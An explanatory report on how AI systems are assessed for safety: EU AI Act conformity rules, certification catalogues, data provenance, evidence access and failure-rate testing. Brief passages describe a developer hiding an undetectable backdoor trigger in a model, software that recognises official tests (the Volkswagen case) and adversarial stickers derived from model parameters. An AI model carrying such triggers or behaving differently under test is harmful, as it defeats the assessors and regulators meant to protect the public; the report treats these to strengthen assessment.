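According to the preamble to the original Act, legislators limited third-party assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had little experience with such systems. Later events partly support that decision. EU countries were late in setting up their assessment systems, and the amendment had to let notified bodies from other product laws assess AI for a transitional period. Requiring outside assessment of every hiring tool and credit model would have made the shortage of assessors worse. An outside assessment also takes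 time and money, which is hardest on small firms, and without finished standards the assessor would have little to compare the product with.

The opposing argument is that even honest developers are poor judges of their own systems. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) lists mistakes that auditors from TÜV AUSTRIA, an Austrian certification company, found in practice. Some developers had put images from one video into both the training data and the test data, so the test partly measured the model's memory. Others had test sets too small to support any firm conclusion, or had not checked how the AI Act classified their product. TÜV AUSTRIA sells audits, so it has an interest in reporting such mistakes, and the paper doesn't state how common they were. Still, the mistakes are specific and plausible, and a team that makes one will probably miss it when assessing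 its own system.

Complaints are a weak substitute for having an assessor check hiring software, because a rejected applicant, unlike a passenger caught in lift doors, rarely learns that the software made an error. An authority can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but only if it discovers the violation.

Who assesses a system also doesn't depend on how severe a failure could be. The listed uses include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. A failure there could endanger thousands of people, yet the developer assesses the system without an outside body, while a camera in a lift door may need a notified body. The main reason is that lifts had notified bodies long before the AI Act and software for running a water network did not. The shortage of assessors is a better reason to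 introduce third-party assessment slowly than to exempt these uses permanently. The Act allows the Commission to extend third-party assessment to the other listed uses later.

### How voluntary certifiers scale their demands

Companies can also pay for an assessment that no law requires. TÜV AUSTRIA began developing a catalogue for this purpose in 2019 with the Johannes Kepler University Linz. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, describe its four criticality levels:

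| Level | Examples of what a failure could do | Standard of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No injury, loss of confidential data, or ethical or privacy concern | Basic competence |
| 2 | Temporary injury, or an ethical violation without an identifiable victim | Industry standards and recognised best practice |
| 3 | Death or lifelong disability, or severe financial damage | Great care, with safety and security measures beyond best practice |
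| 4 | Many deaths, or permanent environmental damage | As for level 3, with every component "formally secured and validated" |

The worst possible consequence of any kind sets the level for the whole system, regardless of its likelihood. In this respect, the scale is closer to aviation's DAL than to the car industry's ASIL. Unlike ISO 26262, it also distinguishes one death from many. Each requirement in the catalogue belongs to a level, and a system must meet all the requirements for its own level and every level below it.

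Winter and colleagues also write that nobody can mathematically prove a machine-learning application correct. If "formally" means by mathematical proof, it is hard to see how a large neural network could ever reach level 4. This had no practical effect in 2021, because the catalogue could be used only for levels 1 and 2. It was also limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the correct answers. Driverless cars were too dangerous for it, partly because a developer may train a car on roads in one region and sell it in another, whereas the catalogue assumes that the data after sale resemble the training data. Image generators were mostly outside its scope too, because a request for a picture has no single correct answer.

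In the 2025 version that Schweighofer and colleagues describe, risk also affects the scores a system must achieve. The developer derives minimum scores from the product's purpose, the law and a risk analysis. For especially critical properties, the statistical test can be stricter, so that an inadequate system is less likely to pass by chance. The paper bases this choice on how much remaining risk the developers will accept, which is a weak basis when other people bear that risk. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, might accept an error rate that applicants would find unacceptable.

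Other requirements stay the same at every level of risk. The developer must describe exactly where and on what inputs the system will work, and must test it on independent data from that setting. Schweighofer and colleagues explain why with the example of a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If it judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, it scores 80% on a random sample but 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. An accuracy figure is therefore meaningless without a description of the sample, whether the parts are for toys or for aircraft.

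*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), a paper on the same approach, described TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate as the only one on sale that covered the quality of the finished AI system as well as its development. However, Schweighofer and colleagues state that the certificate is not part of an accredited scheme and cannot replace the assessment that the AI Act requires. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) adds that the full catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot use it. Developers receive a description of the requirements, but the auditor keeps the detailed notes on what counts as proof. Customers therefore have little way to judge how demanding the audit was.

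The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS has published its catalogue for developers and assessors in full. The catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), rates a system's need for protection as low, medium or high in each of six areas, rather than giving the system one overall level. The areas are fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. If the need in an area is low, the assessor can skip that area. The scratch detector, for example, would probably need no fairness assessment. Reliability can never be rated low, because that would mean the system's errors did not matter and random answers would do just as well.

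For each remaining area, the developer analyses the risks, sets measurable criteria where possible and argues that the system meets them. The procedure is the same for medium and high needs, though a high need may call for closer attention. The catalogue sets no universal pass marks because a threshold that suits one application would be too strict or too lenient for another. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of translation software, for which a German standardisation roadmap recommends a BLEU score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. The score measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Even a high score does not show how often the software gets a dose wrong.

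The two catalogues would differ in how they treat a medical records program that could leak secrets but not injure anyone. Under TÜV AUSTRIA's 2021 rules, the possible leak would set the level for the entire audit, while Fraunhofer's assessor could concentrate on data protection and spend less effort elsewhere. Fraunhofer's approach saves work but leaves more to the assessor's discretion, and two assessors could reasonably set different thresholds for the same program. It also allows some gaps if closing them would cause worse problems, for example if a more transparent system would be easier to attack.

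### The United States

The United States has no general law that sorts AI uses and requires an assessment of the dangerous ones. The duties depend on the product. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical AI programs before sale. Hiring software needs no federal approval, and discrimination law usually applies only after an employer has used the software and somebody has complained.

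Since 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, which is much less than the AI Act requires, but an outsider must carry it out. In the EU, the developer of the same tool may do its own assessment.

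## The evidence developers must supply

The EU's AI Act requires far more evidence from the developer of a high-risk system than New York requires for a hiring tool. The developer must describe the system, justify its design and report its tests, and may also have to give outsiders access to the training data, trained model or source code. Companies are most reluctant to share the model and the code, because a competitor who obtained them could copy the product.

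An automatic braking system with a trained pedestrian detector illustrates what an assessor can learn from each kind of evidence. Cars go through vehicle type approval rather than the Act's own procedure, but the assessor has to answer the same questions.

### Descriptions, designs and test reports

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the documents the Act requires. It starts with a general description of the system, including its intended purpose, version, hardware, user interface and instructions for use. An assessor needs this description to decide which other evidence is relevant. If the braking system is for city streets at up to 30 miles an hour, the assessor needs tests on dark side streets and will learn little from tests on motorways.

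Besides the general description, the Act requires design documents that explain the developer's main choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs made to meet the legal requirements. Suppose the developer trained the detector to label as many objects as possible correctly. Cars outnumber pedestrians on most roads, so training could raise the total by making the detector better at recognising cars but worse at recognising people. An assessor could spot that danger in the design documents but not in the general description, which would be the same whatever the detector was trained to optimise.

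The developer must also document its risk management, the foreseeable ways the system could cause harm, the measures that let people oversee the system, and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people.

An assessor can learn from these documents what the developer meant to build, but needs test reports to judge how well it works. The Act requires the developer to explain why its performance measures suit the system, describe the main characteristics of the test data, and supply test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An investigator who later finds a false figure can use the signatures to identify whom to ask.

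A test result is only meaningful when compared with a requirement. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows the car industry's specification for AI safety to derive a requirement for a stop-sign detector. It starts from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, then accounts for how many images the camera takes of each sign and how much room the car needs to stop without braking hard. The detector must therefore find the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

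A detector could score 96% against the first of those requirements and still be dangerous. Suppose it finds every sign within 40 metres but only half of those farther away. If just 8% of the test images show distant signs, it scores 96%. But a car approaching a sign at a steady speed takes half its images from beyond 40 metres. On the road, the detector would find the sign in only 75% of the images, and the misses would come when the car should start to brake.

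Very high scores need the same scrutiny. The trade publication All About Industries points out that a pedestrian detector with 99.9% accuracy still makes hundreds of errors in practice. At 30 images a second, it would make about 108 errors an hour. As with the faded "no entry" signs, the danger depends on whether the errors are scattered across many pedestrians or fall on the same few.

Some of the evidence consists of procedures rather than measurements. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into "controls", which examine procedures and documents, and "tests", which measure how a system behaves. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls. An assessor who followed them would confirm that a person can take over from the system, but would not measure how long a distracted person needs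 to do so. For a car, that time could be more important, as NHTSA's lane-centring study suggests.

The Act requires the same documents for every high-risk system, and it adjusts more for company size than for the severity of a failure. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council let small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, supply the documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. A failure in a start-up's pedestrian detector can be as deadly as one in a large carmaker's, so the simplified form is defensible only if it reduces paperwork without reducing the evidence required.

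### Where the data came from

Even a truthful test report can mislead if the data behind it are poor. Data provenance is the record of where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them. The Act requires this record for training data, where relevant. The record matters because a gap in the data can become a defect in the product. A model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process that produced it, according to a conference paper by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026).

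A hypothetical company uses ten camera cars to collect 50,000 images of pedestrians. The drivers work office hours in summer, so all the images are in daylight. The company sets 10,000 images aside for testing and trains a pedestrian detector on the rest. The detector finds 99% of the pedestrians in the test images, and the company reports this honestly.

The detector finds only 60% of pedestrians after dark. If a quarter of the pedestrians it meets on the road appear after dark, it misses about 11% of all pedestrians, instead of the 1% measured on a test set with no night scenes. A larger test set from the same cars would also lack night scenes and give the same score. An assessor who knows when each car was on the road can see the problem within minutes.

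Another company does drive at night, but divides its data badly between training and testing. Its cameras take ten images a second, so the same pedestrian appears in dozens of nearly identical ones. The company picks its test images at random, and 40% of them have a near-copy in the training data. The detector finds 99.5% of the pedestrians in these images, partly from memory, and 93% in the others. Its overall score of 95.6% would pass a 95% requirement, although it would fail if tested only on pedestrians it had never seen.

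TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors reported finding this mistake in practice. The remedy is to assign whole trips, rather than single images, to either training or testing. To check that, an assessor has to know which trip each image came from, a detail that a summary of the data leaves out.

Labels can hide failures too. People usually mark the pedestrians in the images, following written instructions. If the instructions tell them to skip anyone mostly hidden behind a parked car, the detector learns to ignore a child about to step into the road from behind one. The test labels follow the same instructions, so the test counts ignoring the child as correct. Data cleaning carries a similar danger, because a program that deletes unusual images as errors may delete the few that show heavy rain or a pedestrian lying on the ground.

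Many developers also start from a network that another firm has trained, and may never have seen the original data. The Act requires them to disclose this. Under the amended rules, the developer and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs. However, the European Parliament and Council exempted suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. A developer that builds its detector on a free image-recognition network may therefore be unable to compel anyone to answer questions about the data.

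The two companies' mistakes would have different legal consequences if their products needed assessment by a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the procedure for notified bodies, a system whose training data fall short of the requirements cannot get a certificate. The notified body must give specific reasons about the data, and the developer must retrain the system before applying again. That would apply to the detector trained without night scenes. The other company may have good training data and a bad test, in which case the notified body could demand a new test.

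The first company might also avoid retraining by selling its system for daytime use only, since the Act's data requirements depend on the system's intended purpose. An assessor would then have to ask what stops customers from using it at night.

### Data rules for cars and aircraft

The Act's requirements for data are broad. According to Buscemi and colleagues, data sets must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Industry documents contain more of the detail an assessor needs.

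For cars, that document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which Hawkins applied to stop signs. ISO can issue a PAS, or "publicly available specification", faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a separate life cycle for data sets, in which engineers analyse a data set's safety, write requirements for it, design it and then build it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar framework, which runs from collecting and labelling the data to maintaining them and includes safety analyses to find hazards caused by shortcomings in the data.

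For the detector with no night scenes in its data, such an analysis would resemble the hazard studies that engineers already do for brakes. The engineers would identify the missing condition, work out that the car might hit a pedestrian after dark, and require enough images from streets with good, poor and no lighting. The assessor could then check the data against that requirement.

Hawkins describes the inputs to such a system by road conditions and by the technical form of the images, such as their size and resolution. The road conditions are based on the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the vehicle is designed. Engineers refine both descriptions as they learn what affects the detector. They must also report the conditions in which it is known to perform poorly, so that the rest of the car can compensate. For example, software could reject images that are too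 dark and put the car into a safe state.

Aviation's counterpart is "learning assurance", the methods EASA wants applicants to use to show that a trained model is fit for its purpose. EASA's 2024 guidance says data management should aim for data that is correct, complete and representative. A data set is complete if it covers all the conditions in which the system will work, and representative if those conditions occur in roughly their real proportions.

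A data set can be representative without being complete, or the reverse. Images from a year of ordinary flights may be representative but contain hardly any landings in heavy snow. If the developer adds thousands of snowy landings, the data become more complete but less representative, and the average score no longer predicts performance on an ordinary day. An assessor therefore needs separate results for each condition, along with how often that condition occurs in real operation.

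The car and aviation documents agree on much of the substance. Both link the data to the operational design domain and leave the developer to justify how much data is enough. They differ more in legal force. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. EASA approves aircraft itself, and its guidance is gradually becoming rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act, and in June 2026 it released a third version of its guidance for comment. EASA says the new version covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions.

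EASA also adjusts the evidence it requires to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the system, while the AI Act hardly adjusts it to risk within its high-risk category. EASA's conference paper gives the example of software tools that aviation companies use. A tool needs separate approval if its output goes unchecked into a safety-related task, but may not need it if someone independently checks everything the tool produces.

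### What the model and the code reveal

A network can learn the wrong thing from good data. If most pedestrians in the training images are on striped crossings, a pedestrian detector may learn to detect the stripes instead of the people. It would still score well if the test images came from the same streets. An assessor who can run the model could discover this by testing it on images of people on plain asphalt and images of empty crossings.

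A network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, determine exactly how it turns an image into an answer. An assessor who has them can use a computer to calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the result. The assessor can then search directly for small changes that make the network miss a pedestrian, instead of trying thousands of images and hoping to find one. The assessor can also examine which parts of the network respond to the person and which to the stripes, though the results are often hard to interpret.

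Source code reveals much less about a trained model than about conventional software. A reviewer can read the braking controller's rule in its code, but the detector's code mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The same code could recognise cats if it had different parameters, so a reviewer could read every line without learning whether the detector recognises children at night.

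The code around the model still matters. If it brightens images in the laboratory but not in the car, the test results don't apply on the road. The training code shows whether test images entered the training data. Code can also reveal deliberate cheating. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise an official emissions test, and fully cut emissions only then. The cars passed the laboratory tests, but researchers found higher emissions when they measured them on the road.

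### Who may see what under the AI Act

A developer's application to a notified body includes the technical documentation. Where relevant, Annex VII also gives the notified body "full access", which can be remote, to the training, validation and test data it needs for its work. (Developers use validation data to adjust a model before the final test.) The notified body may demand more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if it isn't satisfied with the developer's.

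The notified body can see the model and its relevant parameters only as a last resort. Access must be necessary to judge whether the system meets the requirements, all other reasonable means must have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

National market surveillance authorities can check a product after it goes on sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, they have similar access to documents and data. They can also obtain source code through a reasoned request, but only if they need it to assess whether the system complies. They must first have exhausted tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. They must keep whatever they receive confidential.

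| Evidence | Notified body, before sale | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and test reports | With the application | Full access, where relevant and necessary |
| Training, validation and test data | Full access, where relevant and necessary | Full access, where relevant and necessary |
| Trained model and parameters | Last resort, on a reasoned request | No express right in Article 74 |
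| Source code | No express right in Annex VII | On a reasoned request, under both conditions |

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act would have given notified bodies the source code. The final version gives them the model instead, which suits machine learning better because the model contains most of what they would want to examine. But the rules for authorities still refer to source code and do not mention parameters. An authority investigating a fatal failure might have to argue that parameters count as documentation or code, or rely on its general powers to inspect and test products.

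The amended Act extends the notified body's powers over data, tests and models to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Hiring software has no notified body, so perhaps no outsider reads its documents before it is sold.

The Commission's AI Office takes the place of the national authorities for some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The European Parliament and Council let the AI Office ask for data or source code by "simple request", which the company may decline, or by a binding decision. If the company ignores a binding decision, it can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

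### The dispute over access

An assessor with black-box access can only give a system inputs and look at its outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine its parameters. Companies generally prefer black-box assessment because they can offer it through an online interface without disclosing the system's internals.

Many researchers consider black-box access, which lets assessors query a system and see only its outputs, inadequate for serious risks. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that assessors need access to a model's parameters to search efficiently for failures and examine its inner workings. They also wanted assessors to see documents and data showing how the developer built the model. Auditors need such background even for simple systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert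 and colleagues (2026) cite research attributing the limited effect of past audits partly to their focus on outputs, which kept auditors from understanding the organisation around the system.

The main objection to giving assessors a system's parameters and data sets is that these can leak. The parameters fit in a file, and anyone who copies it has the product without paying to train it. An attacker could also use the parameters to design a sticker that hides its wearer from a pedestrian detector, using the same calculations that an assessor uses to find weaknesses. The data sets may show the faces and number plates of people who never expected a stranger to study them.

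Assessors can reduce these risks by working at the developer's premises, or by sending their calculations to a computer that the developer controls and receiving only the results. They must then check that the model on that computer is the one on sale. A digital fingerprint of the file can confirm this, provided the assessor can also take one from a finished product. The remaining risk of a leak seems acceptable for a system that could kill people, but is harder to justify for one whose errors only annoy its users.

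In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can hide a trigger in certain simple kinds of model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody could find the trigger in a realistic time, even with full access to the model's parameters. An assessor therefore cannot rule out sabotage by inspecting the model alone, and still needs to know who trained it and how.

Trade agreements also limit when regulators can demand source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in effect since 2020, forbids each country to demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling software from the others. A regulator may still demand code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure. The EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom contains a similar ban, though its general exceptions can also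 cover certification procedures. Case-by-case requests for source code under the AI Act fit such clauses better than a routine demand before every sale would.

These clauses may matter less for machine learning than one would expect from the debate over them, because an assessor usually learns more from the data and the model than from the code. They would matter more if a court decided that parameters were a form of source code or algorithm. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada does not mention parameters.

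The Act's last-resort rule could allow notified bodies more access to models where failures are more severe. If a detector must almost never miss a pedestrian, no practical number of tests may be enough to show that it meets that standard, and the notified body could soon argue that it has exhausted other means. Ordinary tests will usually be enough for a system that is allowed frequent errors. The high-risk requirements don't apply yet, so it is too soon to know how readily notified bodies will ask for access to a model.

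### A grade for missing evidence

An assessor who hasn't seen enough cannot honestly call a system either safe or unsafe. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, have built a prototype for independent assessments that treats this as a result in its own right. It has four overall grades:

1. The assessor did not have adequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of basic industry expectations.
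3. The system meets basic expectations, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and the most advanced industry standards.

A company with a poor product gains nothing by withholding evidence, because inadequate access gets the lowest grade. Under the AI Act, a notified body without adequate access could refuse the certificate and explain why to the applicant, but an outsider who saw only the refusal would not know whether the system was bad or the evidence was missing.

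The assessor begins by interviewing people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to users and people the system affects. The assessor also collects the data, models, documents and source code, including the code the developer used to analyse test results. The assessor then uses a detailed scale to rate each stage of the work, from the original idea to monitoring after release. Process and outcome get separate ratings, so a team can score poorly on process even if its model works.

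Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. The first labelled documents at a large private firm, which had already stopped using it. The second, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, but no members of the public affected by either. They also asked six experts for their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. They found early signs that the method was usable and could uncover problems specific to each system.

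Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They carried out both trials themselves and used the first to develop the rating scale, so that trial could hardly serve as an independent test of the scale. Neither trial involved a system that could physically injure anyone.

The scale would also need different weights for safety-critical products. It is meant to suit any use and weights every category equally, so how well a system fits into a company's existing work counts as much as a category on testing. An assessor of a pedestrian detector would have to give far more weight to whether it works at night.

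## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The number of night-time tests an assessor needs to judge whether a pedestrian detector works at night depends mainly on how rare its failures have to be. A tester can support a claim of one failure in a hundred in an afternoon, but a claim of one in a billion may take thousands of years.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that one result has no bearing on the next. The system passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p if a system with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

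(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

n ≈ 3/p

Over that many trials, a system with failure rate p would fail three times on average.

Suppose the maker of an image generator promises that at most one picture in 100 will have a visible defect, such as a six-fingered hand. The exact formula requires a test of 299 pictures, all without such defects, and one person could check them in an afternoon.

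The natural benchmark for cars is the death rate with human drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculated that a developer would have to drive a driverless car 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

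An aircraft function whose failure would be catastrophic may fail at most once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying nonstop. A thousand aircraft would need 340 years.

The 95% is the chance that the test rejects a product whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, not the probability that a product that passes is good enough. If 100 developers each submit an image generator that spoils exactly one picture in 100, about five will pass. Good products can also fail. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times safer has a 74% chance.

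### When the test finds a failure

A longer test can allow for some failures. The tester needs about 3/p trials with no failures, about 4.7/p with one, and about 6.3/p with two.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 bad picture in 100 | 299 pictures | 473 | 628 |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 435 million | 578 million |
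| At most 1 failure per billion hours | 3.0 billion hours | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

The tester has to choose the permitted number of failures before starting. Suppose a developer plans a test of 299 pictures with no failures allowed, finds one bad picture, and extends the test to 473 pictures with one failure allowed. A generator that produces one bad picture in 100 then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

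The developer usually also repairs the fault, so the earlier trials tested a different product. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. They think the only way to regain confidence is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

Showing that a car is only slightly safer than human drivers takes even more miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the car about 43, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and similar estimates use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The approximation is reasonable with 43 expected deaths,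 and the 275-million-mile figure does not depend on it.

### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest limits

Engineers knew about this problem long before driverless cars. In the early 1990s, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Testing a single copy until it failed once would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

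They also examined a popular shortcut, which is to plot how the failure rate falls as developers find and remove bugs, then extend the line. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

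Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If a program handled one input a day and a computer could test it on ten a second, testing time would fall to about 16 months. This doesn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, or with a pedestrian detector that examines 30 images a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect only an even chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing. To be confident of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer would have had to believe before the test that the program would run that long.

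The strict limits are still sensible. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, if a function fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many such functions, so a much looser limit would make accidents likely. Aviation authorities therefore regulate how developers work instead of relying on tests alone.

### Starting from what engineers already know

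Prior knowledge can shorten a test considerably if there is good reason to trust it. But engineers who have to put a probability on every possible failure rate may add assumptions they cannot justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The calculation then uses the full set of probabilities that leads to the least favourable conclusion while still fitting that belief.

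If no deaths occur, the least favourable assumption for the other 10% is that the car is only just worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds that the car is the safe one start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to slightly more than double them. Over 69 million miles, the safe car would almost certainly cause no deaths, while the slightly worse-than-human car would have about a 47% chance of causing none. Driving 69 million miles without a death is therefore enough, which is a quarter of the RAND figure.

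With a prior confidence of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must rise 171-fold. That takes 476 million miles, considerably more than the RAND figure.

A single death can remove the advantage of a strong prior belief. Suppose a developer wants to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles and one person dies during the test. The test must cover 1.15 billion miles if the developer treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, but 3.88 billion with the 90% belief and the conservative method. The least favourable assumption is now that a safe car would be almost perfect, with one death in a million billion miles, so even one death is strong evidence against the car being safe.

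A confidence of 90% would be hard to justify. One possible basis is the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who initially knows nothing about a method and then sees it succeed in all n trials. The chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a confidence of 90% requires eight successes in a row. Here a success is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, so someone would already have had to demonstrate that level of safety for eight cars.

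Zhao and colleagues suggest relying instead on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check these by conventional methods. As with the depot vans' emergency braking, this helps only if the subsystem can recognise danger without relying on the network whose errors it is meant to catch.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction of failure-free operation about ten times as long as the test. Only a few aircraft of a new type fly at first, so the authority might need confidence for just the first 100,000 hours, which a 10,000-hour test would provide. Failure-free operation in the first year would then support confidence in the second, when more aircraft are in service. However, Bloomfield and Rushby doubt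 that systems with machine learning qualify for this approach, because nobody understands these systems well enough to have that initial confidence.

Less dangerous machines need much less testing. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles in restricted places such as farms, where a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles might be acceptable. Given a strong prior belief that the vehicle meets this limit, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough. Without that belief, about 3,000 are needed.

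### Milder events, simulators and fleets

Developers can also count injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/p rule, about 4 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash would show that a car is no worse than human drivers on that measure.

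These milder events are useful evidence about deaths only if the ratio of deaths to milder events stays the same. Suppose a driverless fleet has half as many crashes as human drivers, but each crash is three times as likely to kill, perhaps because the cars avoid bumps in car parks but overlook people lying in the road. Deaths would then be 50% higher despite the fall in crashes. The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that puts the true number of crashes at 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported number. A company that records every scrape will therefore look worse than it should when compared with human drivers, who leave many crashes unreported.

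Some developers have cited a fall in "disengagements", in which a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues accept this trend as useful for planning but not as evidence of safety. Takeovers depend partly on how nervous the human driver is, and most probably prevent nothing worse than an awkward manoeuvre.

By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. But as the number of trials stops being the obstacle, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each result as a pass or failure is correct. If there is one chance in 100 that the simulator leaves out a deadly situation, no number of simulated miles can raise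 confidence in the failure-rate claim above about 99%. Marking errors weaken small tests too. If the person checking the 299 pictures overlooks one defect in five, a clean result supports an upper limit on the defect rate of about 1.25% rather than 1%.

Data from cars in commercial service avoid the problem of realism. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 275 million miles in about two and a half years. But if the cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would on average have killed three people by then. Fleet data can give reason to keep or reverse a decision to allow the cars, but somebody has to make that decision first. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a less strict requirement for a system's early years. They consider that more honest than claiming that the available evidence proves the system meets the strict one.

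### A public limit and a black-box test

The 3/p rule can be applied only after someone chooses p, and for AI hardly anyone has. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes certification in two separate stages. In the first, a public authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which implies accepting some accidents in return for mobility. The developer could not choose the number, and the people at risk could see and contest it.

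In stage two, the developer would run a statistical test that requires no access to the model's parameters. For an automatic braking system, the developer collects photographs in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian. A program called RoMA then creates many random variations of each photograph, for example by adding glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. For each variation, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the program uses the curve to estimate how often a variation would cause an error. An extension, gRoMA, averages the estimates over all the photographs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper limit is no higher than the authority's number.

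The test measures robustness to small random disturbances, which is only part of what makes a detector safe. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, unfamiliar situations and fairness. The test also uses only photographs in which the network has already detected the pedestrian, so it ignores pedestrians that the network misses outright. A detector that missed everyone after dark could still pass, because the tester would have excluded the night photographs.

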